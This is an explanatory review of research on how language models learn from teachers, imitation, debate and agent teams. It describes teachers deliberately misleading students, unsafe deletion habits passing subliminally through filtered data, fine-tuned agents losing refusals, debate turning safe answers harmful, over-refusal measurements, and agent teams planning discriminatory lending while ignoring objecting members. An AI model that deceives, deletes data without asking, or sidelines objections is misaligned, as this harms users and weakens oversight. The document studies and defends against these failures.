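### What the teacher learns from teaching

People often understand a subject better after teaching it. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar benefit in models. Their main method uses students to choose between a teacher's own solutions:

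1. The teacher writes 256 solutions to a problem.
2. A student reads one solution as a worked example, then tries three similar problems, three times each.
3. The share of the nine attempts that succeed becomes the solution's score.
4. The system adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

Suppose that 150 solutions give the answer 12 and the other 106 give 15. A majority vote would choose 12. But if the teaching scores average 0.2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, the totals are 30 and 53, and the system chooses 15. A flawed solution is more likely to fail when a student applies it to other numbers, so the scores can reveal a correct answer that most attempts missed.

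With the smaller GPT-4o mini as the student, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on 181 competition problems from 87.8% for a single attempt to 96.7%. A majority vote over the same 256 solutions reached 91.7%, so using the student results added five points, or about nine problems. Because the student can be weaker than the teacher, the method could matter for models that have no stronger teacher.

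The method needs similar problems with known answers. In this test, these were the original problems with different numbers, and anyone who can work out their answers can usually work out the original answers too. When the researchers took the similar problems from an ordinary collection instead, the method helped only where the collection contained close matches.

That method doesn't change the teacher, so Ning and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to prefer whichever of its solutions worked well for teaching. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 32.2%, compared with 30.4% when they trained it only on whether its answers were correct. The difference between the two kinds of training is about nine problems out of 500, so it could be chance, and all these models are now old.

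### When the teacher misleads

The teaching studies described here measured performance, meaning right answers, teaching quality, or both. Macina and colleagues call EDUARDO's two checks "safety constraints", but the checks cover factual errors and giving the solution away, not harm. The closest to a safety test is an experiment by Saha and colleagues in which teachers tried to make the student fail.

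One teacher instead explained the questions with the lowest predicted gain, where the student would have done better alone. It did not try to write false explanations, but when it explained three-fifths of the questions, the student's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. When it explained every question, the order no longer mattered, and accuracy was 62.5%.

Another teacher learned from examples containing plausible falsehoods, such as strawberries growing high up on a tree, and wrote similar explanations. Its student did worse than an honest teacher's student, but by only about two points for most budgets, and still did better than with no teacher. The gap may be small because the teacher was bad at misleading its student. It was a small model from 2022, and many of its explanations still helped.

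In this experiment, choosing what to explain did more damage than trying to deceive. Such selection would be hard to detect by checking explanations one at a time, since an ordinary mistake looks the same whether or not the teacher picked the question because of it. EDUARDO's check for false statements would catch some of these explanations but would miss a harmful omission, such as an accurate lesson on finding and deleting large folders that never mentions backups.

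A student trained to rely on its teacher may be easier to mislead. In social meta-learning, the teacher always had access to the correct answer or test results, so the student had little reason to learn when to doubt the teacher. Cook and colleagues didn't test the trained student with a dishonest teacher.

Rewarding a teacher for its student's learning gain could encourage safer teaching if the test after the lesson also measured safety. For example, the student could be given the task of freeing up storage space that contains some irreplaceable files. The teacher would earn a reward only if the student freed the space and asked before deleting those files.

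## Learning by imitating a teacher

A teacher can also skip the explanation and simply do the task while the student copies it. Developers record the teacher's trajectories on many tasks. They filter out the poor ones, typically by keeping only those that completed the task, and train the student to reproduce the rest. For a task x, training minimises

L = −Σₜ ln π_S(aₜ | x, hₜ)

where π_S is the student, aₜ the teacher's action at step t, and hₜ the history up to that step. An action to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's choices.

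Filtering demonstrations only for success leaves in any other actions the teacher took along the way, including harmful ones such as deleting the laptop owner's research data. But a student can become less safe even when every demonstration is harmless.

### Losing safety through harmless demonstrations

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on demonstrations of ordinary web or coding tasks. They then tested the models on ordinary and harmful tasks, including 63 harmful web tasks from a new benchmark, WebDojo. The table shows each rate, in per cent, before and after training.

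| Model and training data | Task success | Attack success | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
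| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Attack success rose in all eight comparisons, by between 9 and 43 points, but not always for the same reason. The Llama web agent became less cautious, refusing 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and only 5 after. Qwen's web agent refused more tasks after training, up from 2 to 8, but it also completed more, up from 9 to 36. Before training, it had neither refused nor completed the other 52. Much of the change in Qwen was therefore probably a gain in skill, as it became able to finish harmful tasks it had previously failed.

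The exact size of the loss is uncertain. In a later test in the same paper, the trained Llama web agent had an attack success rate of 76.2% and never refused. These models are all old, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss of safety in newer models that read stored lessons without further training.

Hahm and colleagues noticed that Llama's refusals nearly always began with "I cannot" or "I can't", and that the trained agent had become much more likely to start by carrying out the task. When they put "I can't" at the start of the agent's responses, it refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

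Their fix, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. In each of 20 rounds, a model such as GPT-4o proposes five openings, and PING scores each one by adding the agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks to its success rate on harmless ones. The best openings guide the next round. PING raised refusal of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while task success fell by only 1.8 points. But the results were uneven, and the Llama coding agent still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks.

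Training doesn't seem to have removed the agents' ability to recognise harm. The researchers found that the web agent's activations still responded to harmful phrases such as "hacking tools". When they shifted those activations in a direction associated with harmful requests, the agent's refusal rate rose from zero to 95.9%, though this method can also make an agent refuse harmless requests. PING doesn't change the agent's weights, so it protects the agent only while the software keeps adding the opening.

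### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and software discards any output that mentions owls or has the wrong format. After training on the remaining numbers, a copy of the original model names the owl as its favourite animal more often. Harmful dispositions can pass to a student in the same way.

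Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that offers a reason. A simplified version starts with a teacher and student that share the weights θ₀. Giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

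Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative for any input. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and the student can acquire the teacher's trait as a result. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its J is different and the argument fails.

The theorem covers only one small step, and it doesn't directly apply when the trait comes from instructions, because the teacher's weights haven't changed. That case resembles self-distillation, with "you love owls" in place of a critic's comment. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, in theory, the teacher's instructions can be identified from such data. In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the numbers better with the original instructions in its prompt (average loss 0.410) than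 with none (0.523). The numbers therefore contain information about the instructions, even though they look random to a person.

That information may be concentrated in a few places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly prevents the transfer.

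Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same base model, but even then some models show none. It can also disappear when the student's instructions differ between training and testing. Traits can transfer between different models, however, when the teacher's data covers a broad range of subjects. The student may also acquire a related trait, which a test for only the teacher's exact trait could miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students also came to prefer similar colours, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's favourite.

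### Unsafe habits in filtered trajectories

An agent might inherit a harmful habit, such as deleting things, as well as a harmless trait like a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers filtered out every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

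The researchers tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving. They trained the student three times and tested each version five times on each task, for a total of 1,500 trials. In a second test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

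Two other students served as controls. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

| Student | Destructive action first, single plan (%) | Destructive action first, several steps (%) | Runs ending in destruction, several steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with no extra training | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
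| Teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

Part of the effect in the first test came from the trained teachers' short plans, not from deletion. Each plan had a single action, so the students learned to commit to one immediately, and sometimes it was destructive. This part of the effect nearly vanished when the agents could investigate first. The student of the deleting teacher still destroyed something in about 23 more runs per hundred than the student of the reversible teacher, which is better evidence that it had inherited the habit of deleting.

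The size of the effect varied greatly between training runs. The three versions of the student chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, all clearly above the original model's 1.2%. When the researchers removed one plan from the training data of the version with the lowest rate and retrained it, its rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Dang and colleagues report that these effects are smaller than in their first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks.

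The habit also appeared in larger models. A Qwen student with 32 billion parameters chose a destructive action first in 22.8% of trials, up from 6.6% before training. The evidence for transfer between model families is weaker. For a Qwen student of the Llama teacher, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the student's three versions ended below the original rate. The rise of about 9 points is also smaller than the 15-point rise that the random-task teacher produced in Llama, so it may not reflect the teacher's habit.

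When the prompt forbade destructive actions, the students usually broke the rule in no more than 3% of trials. The habit mattered when the instructions left the choice open. The laptop owner, for example, neither asked the agent to delete the research data nor told it to keep the data.

### Was the filter a fair test?

The filter searched for 25 patterns, not just the word "delete", and discarded the whole plan if any of them matched. The researchers also had another model read the remaining plans and flag any that hinted at disposal. This second check removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. This strictness makes the experiment a fair test of the usual practice of checking examples one at a time.

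It was also a harder test than most developers would face, because the teacher was extreme. The filter removed 39% to 84% of its plans, but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans. Some tasks disappeared from the training data, and the student might have learned something about the teacher from the pattern of what remained. A developer who saw a filter reject most of a teacher's work on harmless tasks would have good reason to distrust the teacher. But the filter kept most of the data from the larger models, and their students still inherited the habit, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

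A simple classifier could usually tell the deleting teacher's remaining plans from the reversible teacher's by their wording, scoring between 0.85 and 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. But the visible actions in the deleting teacher's plans were less consequential than those in the reversible teacher's, so copying them should have made the student more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what passed the habit to the student. They recommend inspecting the data and also testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks.

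### Blocking or finding hidden traits

One way to block a trait is to stop the student from moving far from its original weights early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, call this liminal training. They add a penalty to the usual imitation loss:

loss = L + λ(t) × KL(π₀ ‖ π_S)

Here π₀ is the original model. The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero, which leaves the student free to learn the task.

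The researchers tested this on five small models that learned from a teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised the probability that a student would name the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.32 points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. Accuracy in mathematics improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, but the difference varied between models, and Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of accuracy. Applying the penalty only near the end of training worked less well, probably because the student had already acquired the trait.

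Liminal training doesn't require anyone to know the trait, but it doesn't reveal the trait either. Egan and colleagues developed a method called STIFLE that tries to find it. A single teacher generates data for several unrelated tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same model. A hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way, whereas the skills learned will differ from task to task. STIFLE therefore looks for

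û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose three datasets move the model 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units towards a trait, and 2, 6 and 10 units towards a skill. The average change is larger for the skill, at 6 units compared with 1 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out. Researchers can then remove the trait change, or exaggerate it until the model mentions owls in unrelated conversations. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, STIFLE found the animal preferences without researchers specifying what to look for, and removing them hardly affected task performance.

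STIFLE always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait. It also assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks. A tendency to delete files, for example, might be useful if many of the tasks involve clearing space.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches the training data for the hidden instructions. It looks for the prompt that makes the data easiest to predict, then has the model put that prompt into words. It named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the next-best method. It also worked on data that had failed to change a student, so developers could use it to find a trait in a dataset before another form of training brings the trait out. It was less reliable when researchers had created the trait by altering the teacher's activations instead of its prompt.

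All three methods were tested mainly on harmless preferences. Whether they would catch an agent's habit of deleting files is unknown.

### Why safe behaviour may not carry over

A developer could avoid some of these problems by choosing a teacher that behaves safely, but the student would still have to behave safely on tasks it hadn't seen. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this is harder than learning to do new tasks, even if the student copies the teacher perfectly during training.

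Their argument concerns how sharply the right behaviour changes when the task changes a little. Deleting the largest folder takes the same steps on two similar laptops. Doing it safely may require opposite actions if only one of the folders has a backup. The researchers measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which for a rule K that assigns a behaviour to each task is

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

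over all pairs of different tasks Q₁ and Q₂. Rules with a larger constant are generally harder to learn from a limited set of examples.

Slutzky and colleagues studied a simple mathematical system in which a controller tries to keep costs low while disturbances push the system around. The task specifies which deviations are costly. An "unsafe" controller minimises the average cost, and a "safe" one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances. Under certain conditions, they prove that

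Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where A describes how the system moves by itself, B how actions affect it, R how costly actions are, and α, between 0 and 1, how closely these effects line up. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the multiplier is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05 but only 0.8 when ‖A‖ is 0.3. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is always more sensitive. In the researchers' simulations it consistently was, including in systems that broke the theorem's conditions.

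They also tested the idea on an agent that created and updated customer records through a web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the students were built on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. One version of the teacher received safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or entering an invalid phone number, while the other received only the task. The students learned from demonstrations of 24 kinds of task, and the researchers measured how far the students' outputs differed from the teacher's, so lower scores are better.

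| Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on 6 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The two students did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the student of the safe teacher did much worse on new ones. The gap was larger for a small neural network that learned to fly a simulated drone. Its error on new destinations was 25 when it learned from the unsafe teacher, 145 when it learned from a teacher that avoided dangerous areas, and 194 when it learned from one that could handle gusts of wind.

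These errors are differences from the teacher, not necessarily unsafe actions. A student that warned the user at a slightly different moment would be marked wrong, just like one that gave no warning. The customer-records test also used a very small student and only six new tasks. Perhaps most importantly, the prompt didn't contain the safety rules, so the student had to infer them from the demonstrations. Developers could also give the student the rules, but this experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

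The results may differ from those of Dang and colleagues, whose students readily applied a bad habit to new tasks, because that habit was simpler. "Delete it" needs no judgement about the task, and an equally simple cautious habit spread just as easily. On tasks where deletion was correct, students of the reversible teacher still chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the behaviour, although that teacher's habit may have been too weak to pass on. Safe behaviour on the laptop is also conditional, because the agent has to delete the folders that have a backup and ask about the ones that don't.

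## Debate and correction among peers

A teacher knows something that its student doesn't. Peers have no such advantage, but they can still correct one another if they make different mistakes. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. For each agent,

first answer: y₁ = π(x)
later answers: yₘ = π(x, yₘ₋₁, Oₘ₋₁)

where Oₘ₋₁ stands for the other agents' answers from the round before, or a summary of them. After the last round, the software counts the answers and returns the most common one.

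*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with simpler methods, using three copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Method | Arithmetic (%) | School mathematics (%) | Competition mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 82.0 | 75.6 | 46.8 |
| Vote without discussion | 94.4 | 81.2 | 51.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 98.2 | 83.3 | 55.7 |

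At least half of each gain came from the vote alone. Voting helps most when the agents' errors are independent. Suppose three agents choose between two options and each is independently right with probability p. The majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 65% when p is 60%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so the vote adds nothing. When p is 40%, the majority of three independent agents is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

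Discussion can also make the agents' errors less independent. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that agents often dropped a correct answer and copied a peer's confident wrong one. With three copies of a small Qwen model, this happened in 28% of debates. Agents also tended to prefer the longer of two arguments, even when its logic was weak. The researchers reduced the copying with a prompt that required each agent to say why its own answer might be wrong and to name a specific flaw in two peers' reasoning. An agent could change its answer only if it added a new reasoning step.

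### Turning debates into training data

A debate among three agents takes at least six model calls if each agent answers twice. Developers can avoid much of this computation by training one model on the results. The training doesn't require known correct answers, because it uses the group's vote instead.

The simplest approach is to train a single model on every answer that agrees with the vote. When Subramaniam and colleagues tried this, accuracy stopped improving after one round of training and then fell. They think the model settled on a narrow range of answers, which left less to correct in the next debate.

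Their alternative, multiagent fine-tuning, keeps the agents different by giving them separate roles and training data. Some copies of one model become generators, which write the first answers, and the rest become critics, which revise answers in later rounds. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that matched the final vote. Each critic trains on sequences of answers that ended in agreement with the vote. Some of these sequences started with a different answer and others agreed from the start, so the critic practises both correcting an answer and keeping one.

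Over five rounds of this training, accuracy on the easier competition problems rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral, both small models that are now old. However, users still have to run the whole group.

Srivastava and colleagues train one model to work alone, rewarding it mostly for reaching the answer that debating agents agreed on, and a little for brevity and correct formatting. Across six models, accuracy on a set of difficult school problems rose by an average of 8.9 points, and the trained models beat three-agent debates by 2.4 points. Gains were less consistent on other problems, and one model lost 2.4 points on an easier set. A second round of training added almost nothing, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy.

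Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) also learns from the solutions that lose the vote. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate for two rounds. If two copies finish with the answer 12 and one with 15, MACA pairs each solution ending in 12 with the one ending in 15 and marks the solution ending in 12 as better. A unanimous debate produces no pairs. Direct preference optimisation, the method that RLHI applied to users' replies, then uses the pairs to make the majority's reasoning more likely and the minority's less likely.

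Both headline gains are for Llama-8B. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 26.87 percentage points when three copies debated, from 32.80% to 59.67%. On MathQA, a set of word problems, it rose by 21.51 points when the model worked alone, from 29.67% to 51.18%. Gains varied widely between models, with Phi-4B improving by only 2.82 points on MATH when working alone.

Discussion seems to have improved the training signal. In one experiment, Llama-8B gained 17.1 points on MATH when the researchers built the training pairs from debates, and 3.7 points when they built them from a vote without discussion. The majority's answers were also a reasonable substitute for the correct ones. With one of the training methods, Llama-8B's debates reached 44.8% on MATH after training on the majority's answers and 48.6% after training on the correct answers.

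Some of the improvement came from learning to finish answers. The models had only 256 tokens for each answer, and before training many answers had no readable result. Qwen-2B scored 0.5% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Training on mathematics raised this to 16.8%, which Samanta and colleagues count as evidence of general reasoning. But that is still below chance, which suggests the model had mainly learned to state an answer. However, they report that gains on other tests remained without the length limit.

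### When the majority is wrong

A vote can't correct an error that most of the agents share. Suppose three agents discuss how to free space on the laptop. Two look only at folder sizes and propose deleting the research data, while the third notices that the data has no backup and wants to ask the owner. If nobody changes their mind, they delete the folder. MACA would then train the model on two pairs that both mark deletion as the better choice, so the next debate would be less likely to include an objection.

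Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify biases the model already has, and that it needs a model good enough for agreement to be a sign of a correct answer. The share of Qwen-2B's debates that ended unanimously rose from 13.4% to 43.4% on school mathematics. Accuracy rose too, but training a group on its own majority answers would also make it more unanimous about shared mistakes.

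These three projects measured performance on reasoning problems, so they don't show whether debate makes models safer.

### RedDebate

In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) tested debate among peers on harmful requests. Three small models answer a request, read one another's answers and respond again, for three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, then labels each of the nine answers as safe or unsafe. If any is unsafe, GPT-4o-mini reads the whole debate and writes a lesson about what went wrong, which goes into a memory that all three models share. LlamaGuard stays outside the debate because models that share a mistaken belief may be unable to correct each other.

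The researchers tried three forms of debate. In the first, the models respond to one another. In the second, a "devil" attacks each answer, whether or not it is safe, and an "angel" supports it. In the third, a questioning agent asks the models for evidence, examples and hidden assumptions, but doesn't tell them what a safe answer would be.

They also stored the lessons in four ways:

- In external memory, from which the software fetches the five lessons closest to the request.
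- In the weights, by training each model on all the lessons so far after every ten new ones.
- In both places at once.
- As blocking rules. GPT-4o turns each lesson into a description of a harmful request with some examples, and software rejects any new request that matches before a model sees it.

The first trio was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The harmful requests in CoSafe's conversations are less direct than those in HarmBench. The table shows the share of unsafe answers over all three rounds, including the answers given before any discussion.

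| Method | HarmBench, first trio (%) | HarmBench, second trio (%) | CoSafe, first trio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 |
| Revising alone, no guidance | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 |
| Criticising own answers by written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Plain debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 |
| Questioner, lessons in memory | 15.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
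| Questioner, lessons in weights | 14.1 | 12.6 | 4.3 |
| Questioner, lessons in both | 6.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Questioner, blocking rules | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

The judge, LlamaGuard, agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 answers. The fall from 38.7% to 21.0% without any stored lessons is too large for its errors to explain, but the difference between 6.1% and 3.6% is much less certain.

Storing lessons in the weights cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers from 15.8% to 4.6% but left Phi's at 21.6%. Using both kinds of storage helped every model in the first trio, perhaps because each covered lessons the other missed.

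Much larger models also gave fewer unsafe answers after debate. Over three rounds of plain debate on HarmBench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading peers' answers from that of getting a second and third try.

### How much the debate contributed

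The most demanding comparison for debate is self-critique using written rules, as in Constitutional AI. On HarmBench, self-critique left 15.4% of the first trio's answers unsafe, compared with 21.0% for the best debate without memory. Debate beat self-critique on this benchmark only when it also had stored lessons, and even then not always. For the second trio, debate with lessons stored in the weights left 12.6% of answers unsafe, compared with 8.3% for self-critique. Debate did better on CoSafe, where self-critique produced slightly more unsafe answers than no revision.

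Much of the improvement seems to come from the lessons. In a test of plain debate with the first trio, the models first answered only once, without responding to each other, and lessons in external memory cut unsafe answers from 36.8% to 16.5%. After three rounds of debate, the rate was 28.9% without lessons and 11.7% with them. With lessons, it rose to 18.4% after five rounds.

Debate may still help by producing better lessons. Asad and colleagues ended each debate as soon as all three models had given safe answers, which cut model calls by 46%. Lessons from these shorter debates left 17.8% of answers unsafe, slightly more than the 16.0% with lessons from full debates.

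Debaters wrote about 2,100 tokens per turn and self-critics about 1,350, so the researchers also gave the self-critics extra revisions until the token totals matched. Self-critique still did worse. Qwen needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate, and for Llama and Phi some extra revisions made the answers less safe. The debaters in this comparison probably also had stored lessons, since debate without stored lessons had done worse than self-critique overall.

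Repeated sampling gives cleaner evidence for debate itself, because more attempts alone did not reduce unsafe answers as much as discussion did. When each model in the second trio answered a request three times independently, 42.8% of answers were unsafe on average, and with five answers the figure was 42.7%. Debate with a questioner, without any lessons, had a rate of 28.9%. Even when the researchers counted a request as safe if at least one of five answers was safe, the failure rate was 29.7%.

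The benefit could also have come from the questioner, GPT-4o-mini, which is a stronger model with more safety training than the debaters. Asad and colleagues replaced it with a small Llama model, and unsafe answers still fell over three rounds, from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. For the DeepSeek model they fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. GPT-4o-mini still wrote the lessons, so the debaters depended on a stronger model for what they remembered.

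The lessons also worked on other benchmarks. When Qwen answered once with lessons from HarmBench in its prompt, it gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of requests from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests with tricks such as role-play, compared with 41.5% without the lessons. Lessons from harmless tasks made agents less safe in Zhao and colleagues' study, but that study tested agents that act, whereas RedDebate tested only written replies.

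### Over-refusal and answers that became unsafe

To check whether the models had become too cautious, Asad and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered without refusing.

| Stored lessons | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Phi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| In memory | 72.8 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
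| In weights | 74.0 | 91.6 | 80.8 |
| In both | 59.6 | 85.6 | 72.8 |
| Blocking rules | 80.6 | 91.2 | 80.5 |

The arrangement that cut unsafe answers to 6.1% made two of the three models refuse noticeably more harmless requests. Mistral's outright refusals nearly doubled, from 16.0% to 30.4%. The other arrangements increased refusals little or not at all. With blocking rules, Mistral answered more harmless requests, a gain of seven points. A filter that only blocks requests can't make a model more willing to answer, so this gain must have another cause, perhaps the software around the model. On ordinary trivia questions, the models refused at most 1.8% of the time under any arrangement.

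Debate sometimes turned safe answers into unsafe ones. Llama and Phi often began with a short, cautious reply, then gave harmful details when responding to questions or to the other models' points. The devil and angel caused the most reversals, while the questioner caused fewer but earlier in the debate. Asad and colleagues consider the reversals useful because they reveal weaknesses that a single answer would hide, which leads to new lessons. That makes sense while developers are testing a model, but if the agents were debating a real user's request, the harmful details would already have appeared.

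Models also have to be able to take part in the debate. Asad and colleagues tested a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. It largely ignored its peers, and the share of its answers that were unsafe rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second.

A very safe model can also be a poor peer. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers about 1% of the time on HarmBench, but it mostly repeated a brief refusal and didn't comment on the others' answers. In one debate, the models were asked for a post falsely linking someone to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. GPT-OSS refused in every round, Grok-3-mini wrote the post and then corrected itself, and the DeepSeek model kept producing misinformation.

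### Teams that divide the work

RedDebate gives every model the whole request and asks each one to respond to the others. Companies more often split a job among several agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents built on the same model. On 12 tasks, the teams generally did better work but followed their rules of behaviour less well.

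Ten tasks were consulting projects based on conduct that US regulators had punished, such as discriminatory lending. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one member wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to imagine the discussion. In the other two tasks, a manager divided a programming job among several agents, who approved one another's code. One job was to recommend news articles that would get many views, and the other was to decide cheaply which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

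Automatic judges scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The researchers scored the programs by running them and counting misleading articles and missed cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
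|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment but stayed the same in news. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. The two GPT models mostly had no gap, but this isn't evidence that their teams were safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format.

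Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received the top ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the consulting gap for Opus 4.1. The rest remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing their source, and they also gave the teams lower scores, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure agreement between raters.

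In one task, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often extended their loans, many of whom were poor or from minorities. In one example, a single agent refused to target these groups and suggested fairer products. In another, a team of agents recommended focusing on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators.

Some team members objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final author was less likely to learn of the objection. Members with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting income, often didn't consider ethics. In other cases, colleagues who noticed a problem added a caution to the plan and let it go ahead.

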